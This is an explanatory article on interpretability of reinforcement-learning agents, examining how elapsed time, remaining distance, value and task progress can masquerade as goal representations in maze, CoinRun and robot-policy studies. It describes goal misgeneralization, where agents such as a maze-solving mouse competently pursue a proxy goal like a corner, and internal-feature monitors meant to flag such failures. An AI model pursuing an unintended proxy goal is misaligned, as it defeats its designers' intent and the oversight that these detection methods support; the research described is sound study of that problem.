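# Telling goals from elapsed time and task progress inside reinforcement-learning agents

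## Agents, goals and internal features

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment in ways that collect reward. Researchers often want to know what a trained agent has learned to pursue, and some look for the answer in the numbers its neural network computes while it acts. They search for a quantity that takes one value when the agent is pursuing one outcome and a different value when it is pursuing another. But other things often change along with the goal during a run, such as the number of steps taken, the share of the task already done and the distance still to cover. A quantity that only tracks one of these can look like a representation of the goal.

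### How an agent learns

Time runs in discrete steps. At each step t, the agent receives a state (or a partial view of it, such as a camera image), picks an action, and receives a numerical reward. The environment then moves to its next state. The agent picks actions according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. In the agents discussed here, a neural network computes the policy. An episode, also called a rollout in robotics papers, is one run of the agent in its environment, from the start until success, failure or a time limit.

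The agent aims to collect reward over the whole run, and later rewards usually count for less. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), an overview of the field, defines the return from step t as r(t) + γr(t+1) + γ²r(t+2) + …, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 five steps ahead adds about 5.9 to the return. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from a given state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes reward as a measure of immediate performance and value as a measure of long-term performance. Many training methods learn a policy, called the actor, alongside a value function, called the critic.

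### The mouse and the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. Every training maze had a new layout, but the cheese was always in the top-right corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner meant taking the same path, so the reward didn't distinguish between the two goals. When the researchers put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

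"Go to the corner" is a proxy goal: an unintended goal that earns the same reward as the intended one during training. A few training mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not be enough to rule it out. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a general setting and illustrates it with a similar mouse example, in which the corner is the top-left one. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training mazes distinguishes the two goals. A mouse that always heads for the corner earns the best possible return in the other mazes and falls short by at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average return is within α of the best. In practice, training stops at a policy within some margin ε of the best, so if α is no larger than ε, it can stop at the corner-seeking policy. With one distinguishing maze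 in two hundred, that policy's average return is at most 0.005 below the best. The theorem shows only that such a policy can survive training; which policy emerges depends on what the network and the training method learn more easily.

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a proxy goal. The mouse still navigates the corridors well but arrives at the wrong place. A mouse that gets stuck against a wall has instead failed in capability. The difference matters for the remedy. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with an internal model of its environment. Improving that model would reduce the agent's blunders, but if the agent plans toward the wrong goal, it would also reach that goal more reliably.

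Both standard definitions of goal misgeneralization rest on behaviour. Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path is under two hypotheses, that it optimises some goal or that it is a mere "device" following a fixed rule. They call the behaviour goal misgeneralization when the first hypothesis fits better but the reward is low. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, and they state that their definition requires no internal representation of a goal. A mouse could therefore misgeneralize without representing a corner or cheese, if it had only a learned tendency to move up and to the right. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, studied CoinRun, a platform game where the intended goal is a coin instead of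 cheese, and found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

Behaviour defines the problem, but observing it does not always reveal which goal the mouse is pursuing. In the training mazes, the paths to the two goals coincide, so watching the mouse there cannot separate them. Moving the cheese can, but someone has to think of the unintended goal before building a test that exposes it. Behaviour may also vary between tests. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a mouse trained with cheese placed anywhere in the top-right 5 × 5 region. The same network went to the cheese in some new mazes and to the corner in others. If a quantity inside the network showed which goal the mouse was pursuing, an observer could read it before the mouse arrived, and a monitor (a detector that reads such quantities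 while the agent runs) could raise an alarm.

### Finding features in a network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A feature is any measurable quantity in those activations. It may be a single neuron or a direction, which is a weighted sum over many neurons.

The simplest method is to inspect units one at a time. Networks that process images arrange their activations in channels. Each channel is a grid whose entries measure how strongly one learned pattern is present at each place in the image. The layer that Mini and colleagues examined has 128 channels of 16 × 16 entries, or 32,768 activations in all. They identified by eye 11 channels whose active spots followed the cheese. This inspection needs no further training, but it reveals only what a person can recognise in a single unit.

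A probe is a small model trained to predict a label from a network's activations. To build one for the mouse, a researcher leaves the network unchanged, records its activation vector h at many moments, and labels each one 1 if the mouse went on to the cheese or 0 if it went to the corner. A linear probe then fits weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high for the first group and low for the second. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the method as a way to study what successive layers contribute. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) applied linear decoders to a foraging agent's recurrent state, the memory its network carries from step to step, and recovered the agent's position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and future.

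Probes need labels, and a researcher has to decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs neither. It is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a few active units out of many. The reason for wanting one is superposition, which Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, explain for robot policies: a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities. The autoencoder has more units than the layer has coordinates. It computes an activity αᵢ for each unit, zero for most of them, and rebuilds the vector x by adding up one fixed direction per active unit. Its training minimises

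‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt vector. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so a larger λ leaves fewer units on. When this works, single units follow single quantities. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported units easier to interpret than those of comparable methods, and *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) carried the technique to an agent that sorts shapes into buckets. One unit there was most active on successful moves of a square into bucket 2, though the case study covered just two closely related rules.

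The units are unnamed at first. A person or a fixed rule names each one by comparing when it is active with known facts about the episode and picking the best match. Ahmed and colleagues stress that such a name means only that the unit is active when the named fact is true. The training objective has no term for goals, so any quantity that recurs in the activations and helps to reconstruct them can get a unit, including a step count as well as a destination.

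### Scoring how well a feature separates cases

The usual score for a feature is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the feature's reading is higher for a random positive case than for a random negative one. For example, a researcher reads a feature once in each of five episodes. In three of them the mouse goes on to the cheese (the positive cases), and the readings are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. In the other two it goes to the corner, and the readings are 0.6 and 0.2. There are 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of one positive and one negative case. The positive case has the higher reading in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

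A feature that ranks cases at random has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. The score needs no alarm threshold, and a detector does not score higher just because one outcome is more common. Published values can be very high. Ahmed and colleagues report 0.991 for telling failed from successful episodes of one robot policy by its named autoencoder units, against 0.988 for the raw activations. AUROC depends only on the order of the cases, so any other quantity that puts them in the same order gets the same score, whatever it measures.

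### Four claims about a feature

Researchers who report a goal feature may mean different things by it. The weakest claim is correlation, meaning that the feature tends to be higher when the mouse is going for the cheese. Decodability means that a simple model, such as a linear probe, can recover the goal from the feature in held-out episodes. A stronger claim is that the agent uses the feature, so its later computation depends on the feature and altering the feature alters behaviour. The strongest claim is that the feature specifies the goal, so it determines which outcome the agent pursues. In that case, switching the feature from cheese to corner should make the mouse go competently to the corner from wherever it stands.

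Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, a review across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, similarly sort notions of representation into states that carry information, states that a system could use and states that it does use. They point out that decoding cannot establish use, because information may be in a readable format and have no effect on anything downstream. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that this gap arises because the researcher trains the probe after the network and separately from it, so a good probe score does not show whether the network relies on what the probe found. He cites an experiment by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained language networks on data in which some property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the networks' activations.

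The step from use to specification is easier to overlook. Baker and colleagues give the example of the frog's optic tectum, a brain region that responds to moving dark spots and drives the snap at prey. Its causal role has been clear for decades, but researchers still debate what exactly it represents. The philosopher Harding's criteria, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) paraphrases them, also require that a state that represents something be able to misrepresent it. For the mouse, a feature that represents cheese would have to be able to indicate cheese at an empty spot and send the mouse there.

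A mouse might explore at first and hurry as the time limit approaches, guided by an internal count of steps. Editing the count would change how the mouse moves, which would be evidence that the mouse uses it, but the count would still carry no information about where the mouse is going. The term "goal representation" is best kept for a feature that encodes which outcome the agent is pursuing and that the agent's behaviour depends on, and the step count meets only the second condition.

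### What else could produce the signal

The central question for any candidate feature is therefore what else, besides the goal, would make it behave this way. A confound is a third variable that moves with both the feature and the goal and can produce their correlation by itself. Suppose that in the five earlier episodes, the cheese-bound readings came from steps 31, 24 and 15 and the corner-bound ones from steps 20 and 6, perhaps because the cheese-bound mice were crossing larger mazes. A step counter would rank these readings in the same order as the feature did, so it would also score 5/6. New episodes with the same imbalance would not reveal the problem.

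An agent working on a task might track three main quantities. Elapsed time, t, is the number of steps since the episode began. Distance to the goal, d, is the number of steps still needed to reach it. Task progress is how much of the task is done, measured by subtasks completed or ground covered. Tracking such quantities can be useful to an agent. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) examines a grid-world task that ends episodes after 32 steps and gives less reward for later success, so the value of a state depends on how many steps are left. The trained agent's recurrent state encodes the time step. Time and progress nearly coincide in robot demonstrations, which are used for training by imitation rather than by reward. *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?* (2026) shows that elapsed time alone predicts how many repetitions of a movement the robot has completed, with 89% accuracy on one task and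 80% on another.

The usual safeguards for probes do not catch a feature that only counts steps. Belinkov describes one safeguard, from Hewitt and Liang, that trains a second probe on randomised labels and subtracts its score from that of the first. This exposes a probe that has memorised its training data, but a step-counting feature would pass because time helps to predict the real labels and not the random ones. A more relevant comparison is with a predictor that receives the suspected confound and nothing from inside the network, which can be hard to beat. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) studies a robot policy that takes camera images and written instructions. In that study, a predictor built from the pair of tasks and the time reached an AUROC of 0.96 on redirected runs. That figure is somewhat inflated because the predictor was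 scored on the data used to fit it, and within a single task pair it fell to 0.76.

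## Why elapsed time and progress can pass for a goal

The mouse usually keeps one destination for a whole episode, while its step count and its distance from that destination change at every step. These quantities can still pass for a goal when the cheese-bound and corner-bound readings are unbalanced, as in the five-episode example. Agents also have good reasons to track time and distance, most directly because value depends on them.

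### Value rises as the goal nears

Suppose the mouse earns a reward of 1 on reaching its goal and nothing before then. If it is d steps away and goes straight there, the return discounts that reward d times, and no other reward contributes. The value of the mouse's current state is therefore

V = γ^d

With γ = 0.99, the value V is 0.90 at 10 steps from the goal and 0.61 at 50 steps. Each step toward the goal raises V by about 1% (a factor of 1/γ). A feature that encodes value therefore rises steadily through a successful episode and peaks at the end.

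Someone searching for a cheese feature could easily settle on the value feature, even though it depends on how far the mouse is from its destination, whatever that destination is. Suppose the cheese-bound mice start 10 steps from the cheese and the corner-bound mice start 50 steps from the corner. At the first step, the value feature is 0.90 in every cheese-bound episode and 0.61 in every corner-bound one, so its AUROC for picking out cheese-bound episodes is 1. If the distances were swapped, the AUROC would be 0.

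When rewards are unequal, value carries some information about the goal. If the reward is 2 for the cheese and 1 for the corner, a mouse heading for the cheese has twice the value of one heading for the corner at the same distance. But a mouse 69 steps from the cheese has the same value as one arriving at the corner, so value alone can't distinguish their goals.

The formula also assumes a competent policy. If the mouse wanders, V is the average of γ raised to the number of steps the mouse actually takes to reach the reward. A poorly trained critic may not match even this average.

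### How episode length ties time to distance

If a mouse takes no detours in an episode of T steps, its distance d from the goal after t steps is T − t. When every episode has the same length, time and distance are perfectly anticorrelated, and the logarithm of value rises linearly with the step count. More episodes of the same kind would not help distinguish a step counter from a distance feature.

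Varied lengths loosen this tie. The following calculation, which does not come from any cited work, shows by how much. Draw one moment from each episode, with every moment equally likely. Let m be the mean episode length, s its standard deviation, and c = s/m. Write u for the fraction of the episode that has passed, so that t = uT and d = (1 − u)T. The fraction u is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of T. (This treats time as continuous, which matters little in episodes of more than a few steps.)

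- The average of u is 1/2, so t and d both average m/2.
- The average of u(1 − u) is 1/6, and the average of T² is m² + s². The product td therefore averages (m² + s²)/6. Subtracting the product of the two means, m²/4, leaves a covariance of (2s² − m²)/12.
- The average of u² is 1/3, so t² averages (m² + s²)/3. Subtracting m²/4 leaves a variance of (m² + 4s²)/12. Distance has the same variance, because 1 − u is also uniform.
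- The correlation is the covariance divided by this shared variance. Dividing top and bottom by m² gives

corr(t, d) = (2c² − 1) / (4c² + 1)

The same steps give the correlation between distance and the elapsed fraction t/T, the usual stand-in for task progress. It is −1/√(1 + 4c²).

| Spread of episode lengths, c | Correlation of t with d | Correlation of t/T with d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
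| 0.25 | −0.70 | −0.89 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.71 |
| 0.71 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.45 |

If half the episodes last 20 steps and half last 60, c is 0.5 and the correlation is −0.25. With the same mean, the correlation reaches zero when the two lengths are about 12 and 68 steps. If the lengths are further apart, it turns positive, because very long episodes contain steps that are both late and far from the goal. The elapsed fraction stays correlated with distance however much the lengths vary. If a researcher pools every step instead of drawing one per episode, long episodes count for more, and the formulas hold with m and s weighted accordingly.

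Even when t and d are uncorrelated, they add up to T within each episode. A plot of one feature over one run therefore cannot show which of the two it follows, and a regression on distance with time held fixed has to rely on differences between episodes. Detours break this identity, so a less skilled agent can produce more informative data than a skilled one. For example, a mouse that walks five steps into a dead end adds five to t and also moves five steps further from its goal.

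In some tasks, the agent's goal changes at a predictable time. A robot that has to put a pear on a plate first reaches for the pear, then moves it to the plate. If the robot always grasps the pear at step 40, a step counter with a threshold at 40 is enough to identify the current subgoal correctly at every step.

### Where an agent gets a clock

An agent's features can include a step count only if the network has some source of information about time, and recurrent memory is the obvious source. *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (Deverett, Faulkner and colleagues, 2019) uses a task from animal research. The agent saw two flashes separated by 10 to 100 frames, then had to wait for the same interval before moving its gaze to a target. An agent with an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, learned this almost perfectly and could also handle intervals it hadn't seen in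 training. The main pattern of activity in its memory rose after the first flash, began to fall at the second, and returned to its starting level when the interval had passed again. A counter like this is unsurprising, because the task rewarded timing. But an agent whose LSTM kept its random initial weights learned the task just as well, so even an untrained memory can retain enough information about time for the trained layers around it to use.

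An agent's internal clock can oscillate instead of rising steadily. In *Emergent time-keeping mechanisms in a deep reinforcement learning agent*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) trained an LSTM agent to mark every fourth frame of a video. Its units oscillated with a period of four frames, and the agent kept time even when the video was blank. A search for features that rise with the step count would miss such units.

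A steadily rising feature may come from the agent's architecture, so its presence alone does not show that the agent needed it. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, gave an agent a different kind of memory, a state-space model, and trained it to pick the longest of three stimuli. During the delays between stimuli, 61.8% of the units ramped steadily up or down, and another 21.0% were active at one particular moment. Such patterns were present before any training when the model had a standard structured initialisation, and networks with random initial weights reached similar accuracy without them.

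A unit that tracks time can also carry other information. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work by Lin and colleagues, in which units that tracked time in a trained agent also carried information about which stimulus the agent had seen. A unit could similarly track both time and the goal, so showing that it tracks time would not rule out a goal component.

An agent without memory can use its surroundings to track time. Deverett and colleagues also trained a feedforward agent, which computes each action from the current image alone. It learned the interval task, but more slowly and less accurately. After the first flash its gaze moved along a fixed path, and at the second flash it turned onto another path that led to the target. The position of its gaze recorded how much time had passed. The researchers call this "autostigmergy", after the way some animals coordinate through marks left in their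 environment. If a mouse follows a similar route through every maze, its position would also track elapsed time. Removing the agent's memory therefore doesn't rule out a time signal.

Transformers can also get information about elapsed time from position in a sequence. A causal transformer processes a sequence of items, called tokens, and updates each one with a weighted average of information from only that token and earlier ones. Most designs also supply each token's position explicitly, but *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that, with suitable weights, the first layer can recover absolute position without being given it. For example, suppose the first token has a marker of 1 and every other token has a marker of 0. If the token in position n averages the markers equally over itself and all earlier tokens, it gets 1/n, which later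 computation can turn into n.

The theorem shows only that such weights exist. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) found the effect in trained language models, where a probe could predict each token's position, and conjectured that the models count the tokens they can attend to. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) instead attributes the effect to the similarity of nearby embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. If an agent's context holds the whole episode so far, with a fixed number of tokens per step, position in the context gives elapsed time. If the context holds only the last few steps, position no longer gives elapsed time once the context is full.

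### Time limits make the clock useful

These sources explain how an agent can track time. A time limit makes this useful, as in the grid-world task that ends after 32 steps. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) writes value in such tasks as v(s, T − t), a function of the state and the remaining time. If the limit never changes, the elapsed time t gives the same information, and an agent could measure it.

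Their smallest example has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. B is a trap that gives a reward of -1 at every later step. The best policy is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't observe the time cannot learn this policy, because A looks the same at every step.

In another of their tasks, a car waits in a queue nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward. Overtaking has an 80% chance, but also a 10% chance of a collision that ends the episode. Agents that received the remaining time as an input adjusted their risk-taking to both the time and the distance left. The car's goal was always to reach the exit, but an observer who saw it start to overtake might conclude that its goal had changed. A feature that tracked urgency would change at the same moment and,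 like the step count of the hurrying mouse, could guide behaviour without encoding a goal.

Time can also determine whether an agent pursues a goal at all. Pardo and colleagues built a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. The agent that was given the time went to the nearest goal when it had enough steps left and otherwise stayed put. A step count helps predict whether this agent is heading for a goal because the time left affects what the agent does. A feature can therefore correlate with the goal because of time, even when the dataset has no accidental imbalance.

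Whether value rises or falls during an episode depends on the reward. In the maze, it rises toward the end. Pardo and colleagues also trained agents to balance a pole for 1,000 steps, with a reward for every step the pole stayed up. In that task, value is the reward still to be collected, so it falls as the limit approaches. Agents that received the remaining time learned this decline, while agents without it learned a constant value. A feature that falls during an episode may therefore also be a value feature.

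### What actors and critics encode

If value is the source of the confound, it matters where in the agent a feature is, because the critic has to predict value while the actor only has to choose actions. In many agents, though, the two share most of their layers. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compares shared and separate networks on Procgen, a set of 16 video games that includes CoinRun. It measures mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The percentages below are for agents trained with PPO, a standard actor-critic method.

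| Information in the features about | Separate actor, change from shared network | Separate critic, change from shared network |
|---|---|---|
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which game level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The action taken between two successive steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two moments are successive | −96% | +324% |

The last row is the most relevant to clocks. A quantity that changes slowly and predictably, such as value or a step count, makes successive moments easy to recognise. Critics gained a lot of this kind of information, while actors lost nearly all of theirs. The level identity in the critic is another hazard, because the level largely determines the route's length and may also determine which goal the agent reaches.

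Garcin and colleagues explain the split with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent inspects parts one at a time and accepts or rejects each. The right action depends only on whether the current part is defective, so the actor's most compact representation has two states, "accept" and "reject". Value also depends on how many parts are left, so the critic has to track that number, which is a direct measure of task progress.

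A separate actor is a better place to look for a goal representation, but it still carries information about value. That information rose by 37%, even though nothing trained the actor to predict value. The researchers traced the rise to the data. The critic had influenced which situations the agent visited, and the observations had become more informative about value, while the share of that information that the actor extracted had not changed significantly. None of their measures covers elapsed time or the agent's goal, so these results are only indirect evidence about elapsed time. In a time-limited task, elapsed time would also be useful to the actor itself, as it is to the driver in the queue.

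### Reading task progress from robot policies

Robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations need no critic, yet progress is readable from them too. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, studied π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images, the robot's joint readings and a written instruction and produces movements. They trained linear probes on its activations to predict

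τ = 1 − t/T

which runs from 1 at the start of a successful demonstration to 0 at the end. One probe reached an R² of 0.95, meaning that it accounted for 95% of the variation in the label.

The first control was Hewitt and Liang's test with randomised labels, run on probes of increasing size. The probes did far worse on the shuffled labels, so memorisation does not explain the result. The second control was a probe trained on the raw observations for one task. It failed completely on new episodes, while the matching probe on π0.5's activations reached an R² of 0.81. The network therefore makes the signal much easier to read.

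Neither control separates progress from time, because the label is a rescaled step count. When episodes vary in length, the squared correlation between the step number t and the label t/T is 1/(1 + 4c²), where c is the standard deviation of episode lengths divided by their mean. This equals 0.95 when c is about 0.11. If the demonstrations were that uniform in length, a linear predictor given only the step number would match the probe. The paper has no such baseline, and it lists the label's conflation of elapsed time with completion as a limitation.

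π0.5 probably does not count steps, since it receives only the current observation. More likely, the probe reads how far along the scene looks, and the scene then serves as a clock, much as gaze position did for the memoryless agent. The results on new tasks fit this explanation. Probes trained on a single task had an average R² of about 0.05 on the others, which suggests that they relied on the appearance of that task.

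Bhardwaj and colleagues also changed the goal in the instruction while keeping the images the same, for example by replacing "pear" with "apple". The probe's output barely changed, so it depended little on the instruction. It could still have depended on the goal the robot was pursuing, because the robot didn't follow the changed instruction either. In a separate test on the fruit task, the robot reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes with a swapped word.

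A second probe, trained to output 1 whenever the instruction was swapped, did respond to the change, but its R² on normal episodes fell to 0.33. The researchers take this as partial evidence that the signal does not track time alone, but the evidence is weak because a clock combined with a detector of mismatches between scene and instruction would give the same result. The signal also did not appear to control the robot. When they shifted the activations along the first probe's direction to simulate further progress, the robot's actions did not move toward those of a later stage, though the researchers tried only one direction, one layer and one size of shift.

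The same group's follow-up, *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026), used the same label and extended the work to a real robot arm. On successful simulated runs, the probe on π0.5 reached an R² of 0.83, and a probe on PaliGemma, the image-and-text model that π0.5 was built from, reached 0.69. PaliGemma was not trained on robot actions and does not pursue anything, so most of the readable progress signal does not depend on having a goal. The follow-up also turned the probe into a failure monitor by subtracting the progress expected at step t from the decoded progress. This puts the step count directly into the score, which is one way episode length can leak into a result.

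Better labels would reduce the problem. Suppose a robot fumbles a grasp from timestep 30 to timestep 70 of a 100-timestep episode. A label based on elapsed time rises from 30% to 70%, although the robot has achieved nothing in that time. *PROGRESSLM* (2026), which tests whether vision-language models can judge progress, assigns a progress value to each key step of a demonstration and interpolates between them. This ties the label to completed key steps, but between them it still rises with position in the video. *VICTR* (2026), which calls elapsed time "an imperfect proxy for task progress", uses another model to estimate progress from each frame, with the episode's final frame as the goal image. Both methods train or test separate progress estimators, and the work on π0.5 has not yet used either to label data for a probe of the policy's own activations.

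## Apparent goal representations in maze and game agents

Games and mazes are good places to look for a goal feature because a researcher can move an object, such as a coin or a piece of cheese, without changing the rest of the level. The best-known claims concern three agents, one that plays the platform game CoinRun, one that solves mazes, and one that pushes boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. Their features clearly track something, but it may be an object's location, a direction of movement or the remaining distance rather than a goal.

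### A coin detector in CoinRun

In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies, lava and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the right end. In 2020, researchers trained a convolutional network, a common design for processing images, to play the game. The network had no memory and computed both its action probabilities and the value of its situation from a single 64 × 64 image. After about 2 billion training steps, it failed roughly one level in 200.

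To find features, the researchers calculated how much each activation in a middle layer contributed to the value, which they called its attribution. Their method scales the activations up from zero to their actual levels in small steps and adds up the change in value due to each activation. The attributions sum to the difference between the actual value and the value when the activations are all zero. The researchers then compressed the attributions into a few directions and named each direction after the images that activated it most. One direction responded to coins, another to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left.

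The researchers tested two of these names by editing the network. Removing the buzzsaw direction raised the share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its losses to enemies hardly changed. Removing the direction for left-moving enemies raised losses to them from 0.16% to 4.69%. The researchers did not report this test for the coin direction. That direction contributed to the agent's value estimate, but this does not establish that it caused the agent to run toward coins.

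The coin direction could also represent other things. Every level ended with a coin beside a long wall, so training could not determine how much each should contribute to the network's value estimate. In the researchers' example, the value should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with much the same result. Their version of the game also showed the agent's speed as a shaded square in the corner of the image, and the coin direction responded strongly when the square indicated that the agent was running right at full speed. Because the coin appears only near the end of a level, a coin detector also indicates that few steps remain.

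When the researchers trained agents on only 100 levels, the features looked much more like a clock. Two such agents completed more than 99.9% of their training levels but only 62% and 64% of levels from the full range. The value rose smoothly through each level, which suggested that the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Since the network had no memory, it must have inferred the time from the scenery, much as the memoryless timing agent inferred it from the position of its gaze.

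### Moving the coin

In later experiments on goal misgeneralization, Langosco and colleagues trained a CoinRun agent with the coin always at the right end of the level, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

An agent may touch the coin on its way to somewhere else, so collecting the coin is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing it. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. It suggests that the standard agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava and from not getting stuck. A probe trained to distinguish episodes where the agent collected the coin from other episodes could succeed by learning which levels have a coin along the agent's path.

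Langosco and colleagues found that goal misgeneralization fell sharply when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication by Shah and colleagues, training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

"The end of the level" is ambiguous, because the agent could be running right or heading for the tall wall. Langosco and colleagues report that further experiments supported running right. They also found that the critic had learned a location as its proxy, while the actor had learned a direction. The 2020 method finds features by their contribution to the value, so it could identify a destination that the critic uses but the actor does not.

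In an early write-up of these experiments, the team also applied the 2020 tools to levels with moved coins. The coin generally no longer received positive attribution. No single direction responded to coins alone, although several responded to coins together with buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team plotted the agent's value estimate over one episode, which rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than in response to the coin. They concluded that the actor and the critic both favoured the end of the level over the coin.

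A published comment accepted the behavioural result but questioned the evidence from features. The team had used the levels with moved coins both to select the most important directions and to measure their attributions. The selection kept only directions with large attributions, so it could exclude a coin direction that still contributed to the value, but less than before. The comment proposed selecting the directions in the original levels and measuring them in the changed ones. Even then, a smaller attribution could mean either that the coin activated the direction less or that later layers gave the direction less weight.

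The comment raised two further problems. The 2020 network was trained on a version of CoinRun with the speed display, which the new test levels lacked, so features that used the display could change for reasons unrelated to the coin. The pictures used to name a direction are also its most extreme examples, so coins may appear throughout them even when the direction gives coins only a small weight.

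The value plot does not depend on selecting directions, but value also rises as the remaining distance shrinks. The wall comes into view late in the level, so we cannot tell from one episode whether value rises because the wall is visible or because less distance remains.

### Cheese channels in the maze agent

Mini and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a maze agent, because they tested its features by intervening on them. The agent was trained with cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 region and, like the CoinRun network, had no memory.

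Before looking inside the network, they examined when the mouse chose the cheese. They collected 5,239 episodes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at some square. Always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A predictor given only the number of steps from the fork to the cheese was right 75.4% of the time, and one given three distances reached 82.4%. The mouse went for the cheese more often when it was close, so a feature that encoded only the distance to the cheese would help predict the mouse's goal.

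The 11 channels that track the cheese encode its location, not just a distance. In channel 55, the clearest case, activations are positive at the cheese's location and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moves with the cheese. To find out what the network uses these channels for, Mini and colleagues replaced their activations with those from a different maze and let the rest of the network run as usual. If the channels matter only because they carry the cheese's location, this resampling should have no effect when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

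Across 200 mazes, resampling changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The researchers also averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, using 11 other randomly chosen channels as a control.

| Resampled channels | Same cheese location | Random cheese location |
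|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese channels. But replacing those channels disturbed the mouse even when the cheese was in the same place (the 0.88% figure). Mini and colleagues call these results somewhat weaker than they expected. They suggest that the channels they picked may have had unusually large effects, and that the average may hide a few important changes among many trivial ones.

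This design also limits how much a time or progress signal could explain. The replacement activations came from a single image of the other maze and stayed fixed while the mouse moved, so they could not encode the number of steps taken or the changing distance to the cheese. If the cheese channels normally carry such a signal, losing it caused at most the disturbance that remained when the cheese was in the same location in both mazes. That disturbance was small at the forks but made up most of the average change over all squares, where differences between the mazes' walls could also have contributed.

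### Steering with one activation

Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, and the mouse often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had chosen this value by hand on one maze, but it also worked in others.

Retargeting the mouse worked better for some squares than for others. The researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and scored each one by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path to it. This mean keeps distant squares from scoring low merely because their paths are longer. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all 11 channels. A mouse that made the right move with probability 0.647 at every step would follow a ten-step path without error about 1% of the time.

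Steering worked best near the route from the start to the top-right corner and became less reliable further away. One researcher estimated offhand that it succeeded roughly 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. Moving the cheese itself attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

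Mini and colleagues call the 11 channels goal representations. A reader of their original post asked why channel 55 should count as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. One of the researchers replied that by "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant the part of the network's computation that attracts the mouse to a target, and that this part includes the location signal. Another researcher said that different cheese channels seem to promote cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions.

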